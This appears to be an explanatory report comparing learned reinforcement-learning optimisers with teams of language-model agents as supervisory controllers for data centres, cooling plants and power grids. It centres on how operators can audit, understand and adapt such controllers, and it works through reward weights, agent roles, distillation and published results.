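# Teams of AI agents as controllers of critical infrastructure, and the demand that operators can audit and adapt them

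## What infrastructure controllers do, and why a learned optimiser is hard to audit

An infrastructure controller is software that reads the state of a physical or computing system and decides what to change in it. Controllers help run power grids, waterworks, railways and large computing sites. Engineers and governments call a system critical infrastructure if its failure would endanger or disrupt a society. A human operator stays responsible for the system and may approve, override or replace the controller's decisions. For decades, nearly all controllers followed rules that engineers wrote. In the past ten years, some companies have handed part of the job to a learned optimiser, a single trained model that maps measurements straight to actions to maximise a numerical score. A more recent proposal would split the job among a team of AI agents that reason and report in ordinary language,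 so that operators can check what the controller did and change what it aims for.

The proposal responds to a practical complaint that operators cannot tell why a learned optimiser made a particular decision. Suppose a company runs data centres in California, Germany, Chile, Singapore and Australia, and an operator sees that the scheduler has moved a batch of jobs from California to Chile, where some of them will finish late. If the scheduler follows a written rule, the operator can read the rule and see that the jobs moved because Chile had the cleanest electricity at that moment. If the scheduler is a learned optimiser, the only complete explanation is the several thousand weights of a neural network, which the computer multiplies and adds in a fixed order, and reading them would not help the operator understand why the jobs moved.

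Those five sites are simulated. Guillen-Perez, Naug and colleagues (*DCcluster-Opt*, 2025) built the simulation at Hewlett Packard Enterprise to test schedulers that spread computing jobs around the world. They trained an optimiser on it and measured the results. They then argued that critical infrastructure needs a controller its operators can question, and proposed a team of agents.

### Layers of control

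Large systems have several layers of control, which work at different speeds. Protection is the fastest. When a relay on a power line detects a short circuit, it reacts within milliseconds and a circuit breaker cuts the line, without input from any model or person. Automatic regulation works over seconds. For example, a generator raises its output as the grid's frequency falls, or a valve opens a little as the water behind it warms. Each regulator adjusts its equipment to reach a target value, called a setpoint. Supervisory control works over minutes. It sets the setpoints, determines which machines run, and moves work between places.

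Learned optimisers and agent teams are competing options for the supervisory layer. A language model usually needs seconds or more to write a message, which is too slow for the layers below.

A cooling plant shows how the layers fit together. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, put a learned controller in charge of the chillers at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose twelve values, such as the target temperature of the chilled water and which machines to switch on. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it to the equipment, where ordinary control loops worked to reach the targets. Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025), in *LC-Opt*, give a learned policy a similar role in a simulation of the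 cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For the cooling towers, the policy only shifts the target temperature of the returning water.

The lower layers limit the damage from a bad supervisory decision, but they catch only certain kinds of error. A relay reacts to a dangerous current but cannot detect that jobs were sent to the wrong continent. A supervisory decision can stay within every physical limit and still waste money, break promises to users or favour one site over another. Somebody has to examine the decision itself to find these problems.

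### Rewards, policies and agents

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error. At each step t, the model receives a description of the system's state, s_t, takes an action, a_t, and receives a numerical reward, r_t. A policy is a rule, either written or learned, that gives an action for each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total Σ γ^t · r_t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Luo and colleagues used a simple reward, the negative of the energy that the chiller plant consumed in each five-minute step. The model learned how to run the chillers through training, within limits that they set separately.

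People write the reward, and training produces the policy. An operator may want to question either one, since the reward may specify the wrong goal or the policy may pursue the right goal badly. These two faults can look the same from the control room.

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then follow instructions and answer questions in ordinary language. In this report, an agent is a software component, usually with a language model inside, that decides its own steps using the role, information and tools its designers give it. RL researchers also use the word "agent" for a trained policy, so "multi-agent control" can refer to either kind of system. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Framework for Carbon-Efficient Liquid-Cooled Data Center Clusters* (Sarkar, Naug and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of trained policies.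 One policy spreads work between data centres in New York, California and Georgia, and others shift it in time within each site. In simulation, the system cut emissions from 3,845 to 3,435 tonnes of CO2. Its agents exchange numbers, so an operator has no written messages to read.

### One scheduler for five data centres

Every 15 minutes, the learned scheduler in DCcluster-Opt processes new jobs and any it deferred earlier. It takes in 34 numbers for each job. Four encode the time of day and of year. Five give the job's origin, the number of processors and graphics chips it needs, how long it will run and how long remains before its deadline. The other 25 give the free processors, graphics chips and memory, the electricity price and the carbon intensity (the CO2 the local grid emits per unit of electricity) at each of five sites. The scheduler then outputs one whole number per job. Zero defers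 the job to the next round, and one to five sends it to the site with that number.

The simulator then works out the consequences. A job that leaves its home region spends time in transit and adds a transfer charge, some energy use and some emissions. Each site runs its queue, and a physical model calculates how much power the computers and cooling plant draw. The simulator then computes the reward and advances the clock. If a job has already missed its deadline, the simulator sends it to its home site, whatever the scheduler chose.

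Much of the input is real data. Guillen-Perez and colleagues took a two-month log of AI jobs on more than 6,500 graphics chips at the Chinese company Alibaba, dropped jobs shorter than 15 minutes, and extended the log to a year by repeating its daily and weekly patterns. Prices, carbon intensity and weather come from historical records. The researchers chose the 15-minute step partly because price and carbon data often come every 15 minutes or every hour, and partly because a cooling plant takes minutes to respond.

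The policy network has two hidden layers of 64 units and about 6,800 weights, compared with billions in a language model. It is hard to read despite its small size because the weights act together, and no single one stands for "prefer clean power" or "keep Singapore free for urgent work".

The following results for the schedulers cover a simulated 30 days and are averaged over ten runs. A late task is one that does not finish within the time promised to its user, which is a service-level violation.

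| Scheduler | Total cost | CO2 | Late tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local only (every job stays at home) | $101,349 | 328 t | 0.02% |
| Round robin (each site in turn) | $100,896 | 329 t | 0.00% |
| Lowest carbon | $99,845 | 311 t | 1.32% |
| Lowest price | $94,119 | 325 t | 1.15% |
| RL, chooses the place only | $92,618 | 308 t | 25.42% |
| RL, chooses the time only | $101,346 | 327 t | 23.12% |
| RL, chooses both | $92,401 | 308 t | 25.47% |

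The full RL scheduler cost 8% less and produced 6% less emissions than round robin, which hands jobs to the sites in a fixed rotation, but it finished one task in four late. The cost gap is about twice the spread between runs. "Lowest carbon", a rule that a programmer can write in a line or two, came within three tonnes of the RL scheduler's emissions, well within the spread, and only 1.32% of its tasks were late. The RL scheduler's advantage was that it kept both cost and emissions low, which neither of the single-objective rules did.

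The cause of the lateness is not settled. Guillen-Perez and colleagues write in their discussion that the placement-only version had no violations, but their table lists 25.42%. The table is more reliable, since it gives a spread over ten runs and its figure is close to the full version's. The discrepancy matters because they blame the late tasks on the scheduler deferring work, yet the placement-only version is the same trained network with deferral blocked, and its tasks are late about as often. Transit delays or queues at a favoured site could explain this, but the published figures don't separate the two. The time-only version's results are also odd. It deferred 432 tasks, made 23% of all tasks late, and saved three dollars compared with running every job at its home site.

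The optimiser's developers had all its weights and logs, but their explanation of its most visible fault doesn't fit their own measurements. An operator on a night shift would have much less information.

### The exchange rates in the reward

The scheduler's reward has the general form r = Σ w·f, where each f is a measure of performance, such as emissions or late tasks, and each w is the weight a designer gives it. All the terms here are penalties. Guillen-Perez and colleagues trained the scheduler with weights of 0.5 for electricity cost, 0.3 for carbon, 0.2 for data-transfer charges, and 0.1 each for late tasks and transfer emissions. Someone who glanced at these weights would conclude that electricity cost influences the scheduler's decisions most.

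But the software also divides each measure by a scaling factor before it applies the weight, which greatly changes how much each measure counts. Dividing each weight by its scaling factor and comparing the results shows how much of one measure offsets a given amount of another.

| Penalty | Weight | Scaling | Amount that costs as much as one late task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity cost | 0.5 | per $100,000 | $100,000 |
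| Carbon emissions | 0.3 | per 10 kg | about 17 kg |
| Data-transfer charges | 0.2 | per $1 | $2.50 |
| Late tasks | 0.1 | 5 points per task | 1 task |
| Data-transfer emissions | 0.1 | per 1 kg | 5 kg |

One late task lowers the scheduler's score by the same amount as $2.50 of data transfer or $100,000 of electricity. That $100,000 is more than the whole month's bill. Over the 30 days, carbon took roughly 9,200 points off the score, transfer charges took off about 840, and electricity took off less than half a point, despite having the largest weight in the file. So the scheduler's low bill must be largely a by-product of other aims. Some of it comes from using 5% less energy than round robin, and the rest is unexplained.

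A manager would be unlikely to approve those rates if someone had stated them in plain words. The rates are in a short text file that anyone can open, but the numbers do not look like the decision they encode. Guillen-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty for lateness was too low, and say that this led the scheduler to put cost and carbon first. The arithmetic supports their explanation on carbon.

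An auditor also has to check the description of a controller's goal against the goal that the software actually used. The conference slides of Guillen-Perez and colleagues name water as part of the scheduler's reward, but the training settings contain no water term. When the researchers added a second learned policy to adjust the cooling at each site, the simulated cost fell a further 12%, to $81,300, and energy use fell 11%, while water use rose from 7,253 to 7,493 cubic metres. The slides credit the combined system with saving 140,500 litres of water, but they use the water figure from the run without learned cooling. With the paper's figure for the combined system, the saving becomes an increase of about 99,000 litres.

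Luo and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They found it very hard to get penalty values from the people who ran the buildings, so they mostly used explicit limits instead, 59 on the actions and 24 on what the sensors should show afterwards. Setting these limits also took long discussions. Facility managers could recognise a bad situation immediately when they saw it, but they had never had to define every such situation mathematically in advance. Sometimes the limits they supplied contradicted one another and left the controller no permissible action.

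### What learned control has achieved

Learned optimisers can still be a good choice. They are fast. A full 30-day run of DCcluster-Opt, including the physics simulation, covers 2,880 rounds of decisions in one to three minutes on a single processor core, or a few hundredths of a second per round. They are also partly repeatable. The same 34 numbers always produce the same probabilities for each choice, but the published tests then drew the choice at random from those probabilities. To replay a decision exactly, an auditor also needs the random seed, or a controller that always takes the most probable action.

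Learned optimisers have saved energy in real buildings, and the best-known example is Google's. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, described neural networks trained on historical sensor data to predict a site's power usage effectiveness, the ratio of its total energy use to the energy its computers use. Other networks checked each recommendation by predicting temperature and pressure over the next hour. In a test on a live data centre, cooling energy fell by 40%. The announcement was a company blog post with a graph of one typical day. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, a 2026 paper, notes that later researchers criticised the claim because it was not peer reviewed or reproducible.

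At that stage operators still carried out the recommendations by hand, and they reported that this took too much effort. In 2017 Google began to let the system act directly. Every five minutes it took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of possible actions and sent the best ones to the plant (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). The improvement over past performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Google had confined the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. The software discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits that operators had set, and the local control system then checked them again. Operators could switch out of AI control at any time.

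Even so, one operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was amazed to see the system use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Similarly, Luo and colleagues saw the controller in their buildings run the cooling towers harder than the old rules did so that the chillers could work less. In cases like these, people who know the plant can work out afterwards why a strange action made sense, but they have to rely on their own knowledge of cooling because the controller provides no explanation.

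Researchers disagree about whether Google's system counts as RL. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) calls it RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not call it RL without a public first-hand source showing that the controller used RL rather than prediction alone. Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, call their own method RL and say its core is similar to the one in Google's data centres.

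An auditor will care more about how the method works. At each step, the controller built by Luo and colleagues generated about 100,000 permissible actions. A set of networks predicted each action's energy use and the resulting sensor readings that had limits. The software discarded the actions predicted to break a limit and usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use, with some allowance for uncertainty. An operator who asked about a choice could therefore learn part of the reason, which was that the chosen settings had the lowest predicted energy use among those expected to keep the building within its limits. The operator could also compare the prediction with what happened. The scheduler in DCcluster-Opt outputs a preference among sites, without a forecast that an operator could check.

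Luo and colleagues first trained their networks on records of the old rule-based controller, which rarely varied its actions. The networks often learned to ignore the actions and predict energy use from the sensor readings alone. Their average error looked fine, and the team found the fault only when they changed one input at a time and compared each response with what cooling engineers would expect.

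With that fixed, the controller saved 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. Each test lasted three months, and control alternated daily between the learned system and Trane's standard rules, which the equipment company had tuned beforehand. Later results are similar. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14–21% in a working data centre, from a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which the policy learned from recorded data. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that early uses of deep RL in cooling cut costs by low double-digit percentages compared with manually configured plants.

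Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, had found a short rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule had been in production for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Although an AI system found the rule, it runs as code that an engineer can read, debug and predict. Anyone arguing for agent teams has to compare them with this kind of code as well as with an opaque network.

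### Audited, understood and adapted

Guillen-Perez and colleagues had in mind the American Science Cloud, a US Department of Energy plan to link national supercomputers, data and experiments. They define trustworthiness for controllers of such infrastructure as "the ability to be audited, understood, and adapted by human operators". A learned optimiser meets some of these demands better than others.

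A controller is auditable if someone outside it can reconstruct and check what it did, on what information and under whose authority. Much of this is easy with a learned scheduler. A log can hold the 34 numbers, the choice and the random seed, and the settings file records the objective someone set. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, so an investigator would need careful version control to recover the one running on the day in question. With good records, a small network's decisions may still be easier to reconstruct than a committee's.

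Understanding the controller is the harder demand to meet. Naug and colleagues hold that the lack of interpretability in deep RL limits its use in safety-critical settings such as data centres, and *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) names it as a key hurdle for job schedulers. An auditor can still feed the network altered inputs, for instance by raising the carbon intensity in Chile until the jobs stay in California, and can run thousands of such trials in moments, so "black box" slightly overstates the problem. The auditor learns something true about one decision from each trial, but gets no general account of how the scheduler behaves and no warning about conditions that nobody thought to try. Some researchers therefore train a decision tree to imitate the network. Guillen-Perez and colleagues instead train a language model to imitate it, which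 can then state reasons in words, and they divide the work of control among six agents with separate roles.

Operators can adapt a controller if they can change its goals and limits while it is in use, without retraining it. The RL scheduler is hard to adapt in this way. Its priorities took effect during training, which took about 12 hours on eight processor cores, so editing their weights afterwards has no effect until someone retrains it. Adding a sixth data centre would increase the inputs from 34 numbers to 39 and require a new network. Other learned optimisers are easier to adapt. In Luo and colleagues' method, a separate step compares each prediction with its limit, so a manager can change the limit without changing the network.

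Adaptability in this sense is a property of the controller. It is separate from the operators' ability to notice a fault, work out what is happening and run the site without the controller, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. When Google's operators switched off AI control in 2018, the on-site rules and heuristics controlled the cooling, so the operators still did not have to run the plant by hand.

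## How a team of agents divides the work

The learned scheduler in DCcluster-Opt picks a destination in one pass through a neural network. The agent team that Guillen-Perez and colleagues propose instead takes six steps, modelled on how a human operations team works. One agent describes the situation and another picks a strategy. The rest turn the strategy into instructions, check them, submit them and report what happened. Each agent passes a message to the next, so an operator can follow the decision as it is made. The agents run in LangGraph, a software library that links calls to language models into a workflow.

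| Agent | What goes in | What comes out | Does it need a language model? | What an operator can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Raw numbers from the simulator | The same state as labelled text | No | The readings behind the decision |
| Analyst | Labelled text, plus feedback from the last cycle | A strategy in a few sentences | Yes | The goal and the favoured sites |
| Planner | The strategy and the waiting jobs | One action per job | In this design, though a program could do it | Where each job will go, or that it must wait |
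| Validator | The list of actions | Approval or rejection | Not for checks of format | Whether the plan passed |
| Executor | The approved list | Commands to the simulator | No | The commands sent |
| Monitor | The results | Measurements and a written summary | Only for the summary | Charts, and the summary itself |

Guillen-Perez and colleagues describe all six as language-model agents, but some of the work doesn't need one. They call the executor "a simple wrapper", and in their conference slides they label only the analyst and the planner "LLM", for large language model. The distinction matters to an auditor because an engineer can read ordinary code line by line and run it again with the same result.

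### One cycle, step by step

The DCcluster-Opt paper reports one decision, with its figures, for a cluster of three data centres. The first site's grid was emitting 194 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the second's 120 and the third's 112. The controller, a language model trained to imitate an RL scheduler, sent the jobs from the first two sites to the third, which kept its own. The paper doesn't specify which of the six roles this model would fill, but each agent would have figures like these to work with.

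The simulator supplies the state as numbers suited to a neural network. Six in the evening is given as −1 and 0, the sine and cosine of the hour, and the third site's carbon intensity as 0.112. The sensor agent rewrites these numbers in JSON, a text format that attaches a name to every value. *Sustainable Control of Geo-Distributed Datacenters by Distilling Numerical Experts*, a workshop paper by Guillen-Perez, Ramesh Babu and colleagues from the same group, uses a similar translation, with entries such as "DC-1 {CPU Avail: 80%, CI: 194 g/kWh, ...}". An operator can compare such an entry with the site's own instruments. A short program can also write it, without the risk of a language model miscopying a digit.

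People decide what goes into this text, and every later step depends on their choice. The simulator's default job description has no field for how much data must move with the job or for the outdoor temperature at the sites. Temperatures appear in the published decision, so the researchers must have added them.

The analyst agent reads the labelled state and writes a strategy. In the paper's sample, the objective is to balance operating cost and carbon, and the third site is "a prime candidate for workload consolidation" because of its low carbon and favourable temperatures. The figures in the worked decision are consistent with this, since the air outside the third site was at 9.3°C, against 25.8°C at the first, and the third site had 40% of its processors and 67% of its graphics chips free. A language model is easiest to justify at this step, because the input mixes numbers with written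 feedback and the output is prose. The operator can also object to the goal here, before any job moves. The sample strategy doesn't mention deadlines, for example, and an operator who had seen the RL scheduler finish a quarter of its tasks late would want to know why.

The planner agent then lists an action for every waiting job. In an example on the slides, it assigns job T-12, which originated in California, to the third site and defers job T-13. The simulator receives these actions as the list [3, 0].

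Suppose T-12 will use 100 kWh wherever it runs, and that the carbon figures hold steady while it does. Moving it from the first site to the third saves

100 kWh × (194 − 112) g/kWh = 8,200 g, or 8.2 kg of CO2.

The same job would save only 0.8 kg if it came from the second site. Neither figure includes emissions from transmission. The simulator assumes that sending a gigabyte takes 0.06 kWh at the carbon intensity of the site the job leaves. Each gigabyte sent from the first site therefore adds 11.6 g, so a job with about 700 GB of data would cancel its whole saving. A job from the second site would do so with about 111 GB.

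The published decision treats the two moves alike. Because the text includes the carbon figures, an operator can see that one move gains ten times as much as the other, and can ask whether the smaller gain justifies the transfer charge and the delay. This makes the explanation more useful than a site number alone. But the operator can't work out the answer, because the explanation doesn't give the data size. The version on the slides mentions "a small network cost" without a figure, and its explanation covers T-12 but not why T-13 is deferred.

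Next, before anything happens, the validator checks that the site numbers in the list exist, that the format is right and that the plan follows operational rules. With three sites, each entry must be a whole number from 0 to 3, and the list must have one entry for each waiting job. A few lines of code can test that. A language model might help with rules that exist only in prose, such as an instruction to reserve some capacity for urgent work. The list [3, 0] would pass the format check even if the third site were a terrible choice. Catching a bad choice takes a stronger test, such as a simulation of the plan.

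The executor submits the approved list and makes no choices of its own. Its log should match the plan exactly, but some jobs may have run elsewhere, because the simulator still sends overdue jobs to their home locations. The simulator records a warning each time, so an auditor needs both the executor's log and the simulator's warnings to tell where the jobs ran.

Finally, the monitor agent sends measurements to Prometheus, a program that stores them over time, and uses a language model to write a summary for the analyst's next cycle. The operator can check this summary against the stored measurements, which matters because the summary influences the next strategy. If it omits a run of late jobs, the analyst may keep favouring the site that caused them.

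Timing makes the monitor's task harder. The next cycle starts after 15 minutes, and every job in the simulation runs for at least that long, plus any time in transit. The first summary after T-12 moves will therefore usually come too early to show whether the job met its deadline. To give useful feedback, the monitor would have to connect each late job to a decision from several cycles earlier, and the paper doesn't describe how it would do that.

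### Questions about situations that haven't happened

A "what-if" agent works outside the cycle and answers to the operator. In their paper, Guillen-Perez and colleagues mention it only in the caption to their diagram, as a tool for "operator-driven analysis". In their slides, they list it among the team's six members and leave out the executor.

An operator might ask what the team would do if the third site's carbon intensity rose from 112 to 150. The second site would then be the cleanest, at 120, and moving T-12 there would save 7.4 kg. The software could change the number, run the analyst and planner again, and try their plan on a copy of the simulator, which would show the operator how this controller behaves under the new conditions. Or a language model could guess what the team would do, without running the agents again. The slides describe the agent as a way to create "counterfactual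 situations", which suggests the first method, but neither the slides nor the paper gives the procedure.

Feeding altered inputs to an RL network is much faster, but the operator on shift could question the what-if agent in plain language, without writing code.

### Liquid cooling and power grids

In LC-Opt, Naug and colleagues divide the work differently. They propose a team for liquid-cooled supercomputers in which one agent makes the whole control decision and the others support it. This control agent is a language model trained on the decisions of an RL policy, and it chooses equipment settings directly from the state of the cooling system. A sensor agent prepares the readings and passes the control agent's commands to the actuators.

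Most of the other agents look after the system over longer periods. A maintenance agent watches the pumps, valves and temperatures for signs of failure, while an agent monitor tracks how well the other agents perform and how much computing power they use. A configuration agent manages the control parameters and the settings of the language models. An interface agent provides dashboards and explains actions in words. All the agents communicate over a message bus, a shared channel for posting and reading messages. An orchestration agent manages the traffic and handles errors. The agents can also call a "Math Toolbox" of validated cooling models to check their reasoning against physics.

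The control agent alone turns readings into an action, so an operator of this system would have plenty to read but no intermediate strategy to examine. If the configuration agent can alter other agents' settings, an audit needs a log of every change to those settings as well as a log of messages.

The software's documentation, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Agentic LLM-Based Digital Twin for Liquid Cooling*, distinguishes between agents that use language models, agents that don't, and plain tools. It assigns reasoning, planning and control decisions to the agents that use language models. Slides by Naug and colleagues present the full team as a "vision", with the control model as one part. A later version, described in Naug, Ghorbanpour and colleagues' *Carbon-Aware RL-LLM Control for Energy-Efficient Liquid-Cooled HPC Data Centers*, uses eight specialised agents and adds cutting carbon emissions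 to the aims.

Power grids need a different kind of decision. Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, built a team that repairs violations of a network's operating limits, such as a voltage outside its permitted range, an overloaded line or a district cut off from supply. It has five agents:

- The topology agent reads the layout of the network and lists the violations.
- The planner, a language model, proposes a series of actions to remove them.
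- The executor carries out those actions on a copy of the network in a simulator.
- The validator recalculates the state of that copy. It either accepts the result or undoes the changes and asks for a new plan.
- The summariser writes an account of the solution and stores the case as training data.

The planner's instructions tell the model to act as an expert grid operator, list the permitted actions and rank them. The model should first try to reroute power by opening and closing switches, then use batteries, and cut customers' demand only as a last resort. A grid company could read this policy and dispute it before running the system.

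The operator would see less during a decision. The planner must answer only with a machine-readable list of commands, so it leaves no written reasoning. The summariser writes the explanation. In the published algorithm, it runs after the repair and receives only the repaired network and the list of actions, so it can describe what the team did but has no record of why the planner chose one switch over another. On large networks, the planner works from a description that condenses the healthy parts of the grid, and an auditor would need that same description to judge the plan fairly.

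Zhang and colleagues call their system an exploration rather than a finished product. *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (2026) describes a team closer to daily operations, which looks after the optical connections in working AI data centres. A planner divides the work on each suspect link into smaller tasks for specialist agents, and a component called the Reflector checks their findings against evidence from the live network. People review critical operations. The team mainly produces diagnostic reports, and a mistake in a report has more chances to be caught than a mistake in a command to a valve.

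### Agents before language models

Engineers divided the control of power systems among software agents long before language models existed. A typical system might have one agent for each generator, battery or group of customers, with a higher agent to coordinate them. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes classical designs that mapped each observation directly to an action, and others that kept explicit records of an agent's beliefs, goals and current plans. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, object that such frameworks rely on predefined rules, fixed objectives and coordination designed in advance. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) notes that these systems also ran in the background and operators couldn't question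 them in ordinary language. But where the rules were written by hand, an engineer could look them up and predict what an agent would do. Li and colleagues want agents that revise their own objectives and form coalitions as conditions change. Such agents might cope better with surprises, but an auditor would have to establish what each one was aiming for when it acted.

### The case for splitting the work

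Nowaczyk argues that an AI system's reliability depends first on its architecture, meaning how designers separate the components, restrict what passes between them and supervise the result. His example is an agent that looks after the electrical systems of a vehicle fleet. When a battery overheats, a planner suggests a cause and proposes tests. A verifier compares the suggestion with known faults, and a gateway runs a simulation before any command goes out. If the predicted risk is too high, a supervisor component may reduce the vehicle's power, which someone can reverse later. If any check fails, the system does nothing to the vehicle and calls a person.

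Teams appeal partly because their agents can specialise. An agent with a narrow role needs less information and fewer powers, and its designers can test it on that role alone. The chip company NVIDIA found that one language model was not enough to handle all the data from its computing clusters, and built separate analyst agents for graphics chips, job records and system logs. This engineering experience doesn't prove that a team would beat one capable model with the same data and tools. To test that, researchers have to run both on the same tasks. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* includes such a comparison for software that answers questions about energy use, and describes the comparison as the first known for a system of this kind.

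The messages between agents also help an investigator locate errors. If T-12 ends up at the wrong site, the investigator can check whether the sensor agent copied the carbon figures correctly, whether the strategy favoured the wrong site and whether the planner followed the strategy. *InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in agent systems, makes similar use of messages between agents. In teams with a central coordinator, the coordinator's messages briefly summarise how the work progressed. The RL scheduler's hidden layers also hold intermediate results, but these are unlabelled.

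Dividing the work among agents makes each part easier to replace. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *LLM Agentic Playground*, a test environment for the cooling design, lets users switch between language models and rearrange the agents on screen. Zhang and colleagues tried six language models as Grid-Agent's planner without changing the rest of the architecture. Four solved every test case, but the weakest solved 44%. So an operator can swap the planner without rebuilding the system, but has to test the whole team again afterwards.

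Replacing an agent with a simpler method can also show whether its role needs a language model. In *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), a conventional scheduler assigns computing tasks from self-driving vehicles, and language-model agents only occasionally adjust its settings. In a run of 200 tasks, the agent that reviews performance could intervene at most twice. The researchers also built a version in which a simple statistical method adjusted the same settings on the same schedule. If the language model outperforms that method, the gain comes from the model and not merely from adjusting the settings.

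*From Detection to Action* (2026) applies a similar approach to industrial plants. Its monitoring agent uses ordinary statistical methods to detect faults, and language models help plan the recovery. Other software handles basic control, simulation and safety checks.

The strongest reason to split the work may be that one agent can check what another proposes. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a language model proposes a route from a faulty state back to normal operation, a simulation agent tries each step, and a validator returns invalid plans for another attempt. A bad plan can then be stopped before it reaches the plant, provided that the planner has no other way to send commands. Nobody needs to understand the planner for this to work, but the checker must fail in different ways from the planner. If the same language model fills both roles, it may approve a plan for the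 same bad reason it proposed it. A physical model or a fixed rule is less likely to share the mistake.

### What remains hidden between the messages

The analyst and the planner are still neural networks that nobody can read, and they are far larger than the RL scheduler. The models available in the cooling playground have 8 billion weights each. The messages they produce don't make the underlying calculations any easier to inspect.

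Knowing the strategy can still leave much of the planner's behavior unexplained. In the worked example, the strategy recommends the third site for consolidating work. A planner could move every job there, or move half and defer the rest, and either list would look consistent with the strategy. The operator can see that the planner deferred T-13 but not why. Splitting the work helps by narrowing the question from why the whole system did something to why the planner did it under a known strategy, but someone still has to answer the narrower question.

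The order of the messages also doesn't prove that one caused the next. The planner may have learned to send jobs to the cleanest site whatever the analyst writes. An auditor could test this by replacing the analyst's strategy with one that favours the second site and running the planner again on the same jobs. If the planner's list doesn't change, the strategy had no influence on this decision. Written explanations, similarly, may not give the real reasons for a decision, and they can be incomplete. An expert who reviewed one of LC-Opt's explanations found that it accounted for the coolant temperature but not for how the controller had divided the flow among three branches.

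Some faults may not appear in any single message. The third site had 40% of its processors free, which could be ample for any one job, but the decision sent it the new jobs from all three sites. The site could end up with a long queue even if the sensor's figure was accurate, the strategy was reasonable and each assignment was sound on its own. To catch this, the validator or an auditor would have to add up the capacity needed for all the jobs on the list and compare the total with the site's free capacity.

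## Passing the optimiser's skill to a language model, and what has been measured

A general-purpose language model has learned from text about carbon intensity and cooling towers, but it has had no practice at scheduling jobs or setting valves. Guillen-Perez and colleagues supply the practice through distillation, which means training one model to imitate the decisions of another. The RL scheduler is the expert and the language model is its student. The process has four steps:

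1. Train an RL policy in the simulator.
2. Run the trained policy and record each state it meets, together with the action it takes.
3. Turn each record into text. A row of numbers becomes a labelled description of the sites and jobs, and the action 3 becomes an instruction to send a job to the third site.
4. Fine-tune a language model on these pairs, which means adjusting its weights until it tends to give the expert's action when it receives the description.

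The student never receives the reward and learns only from what the expert did, so any priorities in the reward, including bad ones, reach the student through the examples without appearing in its prompt. The records also contain no reasons, because the RL network outputs only an action. When the student explains a decision, the explanation comes from the language model, not from the expert.

A student that learns only from the expert's own runs also gets no examples of how to recover from mistakes the expert doesn't make. If it fills one site early in the day, which the expert would never have done, it faces a situation unlike any in its examples, and one mistake can lead to others.

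### Choosing the examples

Naug and colleagues use distillation for their simulated supercomputer cooling system. Their best RL policy was worth copying because it outperformed rules based on ASHRAE Guideline 36, an industry standard. It kept groups of servers between 20 and 40°C 96% of the time, compared with 77% under the rules, and the cooling towers drew 13% less power.

Much of an expert's record is routine, and in many states one action is about as good as another. Naug and colleagues therefore adapt a method called VIPER, which gives each recorded state s a weight:

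l(s) = log π(a*|s) − min over a of log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the expert gives to action a in state s, and a* is the action it took. The weight is the difference in log-probability between the chosen action and the least likely one. If the expert gives three options probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 and takes the first, it is nearly indifferent, and the weight is log(0.36/0.31), or about 0.15. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the weight is log(0.90/0.01), or about 4.5. The software then uses these weights to draw a new training set from the records. If it draws in proportion to them, the second state appears about 30 times as often as the first, so the student gets more practice where the expert strongly preferred one action.

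Strictly, the formula measures the expert's confidence, not how bad a mistake would be. If training went well, the expert is usually more confident where a mistake would be worse, but it can also be confident about something trivial.

The link is weaker for continuous settings such as the coolant temperature, where the expert's probabilities follow a bell curve around its chosen value. If the curve has the same width in every state, as the published training settings suggest, the weight depends only on the distance from the chosen value to the farther end of the permitted range. A setting at one end of the range then gets four times the weight of a setting in the middle, regardless of how much the choice matters.

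Naug and colleagues fine-tune the language model with QLoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the model's original weights in compressed form and trains only a small set of extra ones.

### Decision trees as a simpler student

Naug and colleagues also used decision trees as students, training them on the same records. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements, such as whether the outdoor temperature is above a certain value, and each path through the questions ends in an action. The path is the exact reason for the action, so operators don't have to check separately whether the explanation is accurate.

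The rewards below are averages over ten simulated runs, except those for the standard rules, which come from a separate test. The RL expert scored almost the same in both tests, so comparing results across them is reasonable. Higher is better, but the scale has no meaningful zero, so only the gaps between scores matter.

| Controller | Cooling towers | Server cabinets |
|---|---|---|
| RL expert | 397.39 | 1,721.82 |
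| Tree, weighted examples | 370.19 | 1,695.06 |
| Tree, unweighted examples | 365.46 | 1,537.22 |
| Standard rules | 360.17 | 1,697.08 |

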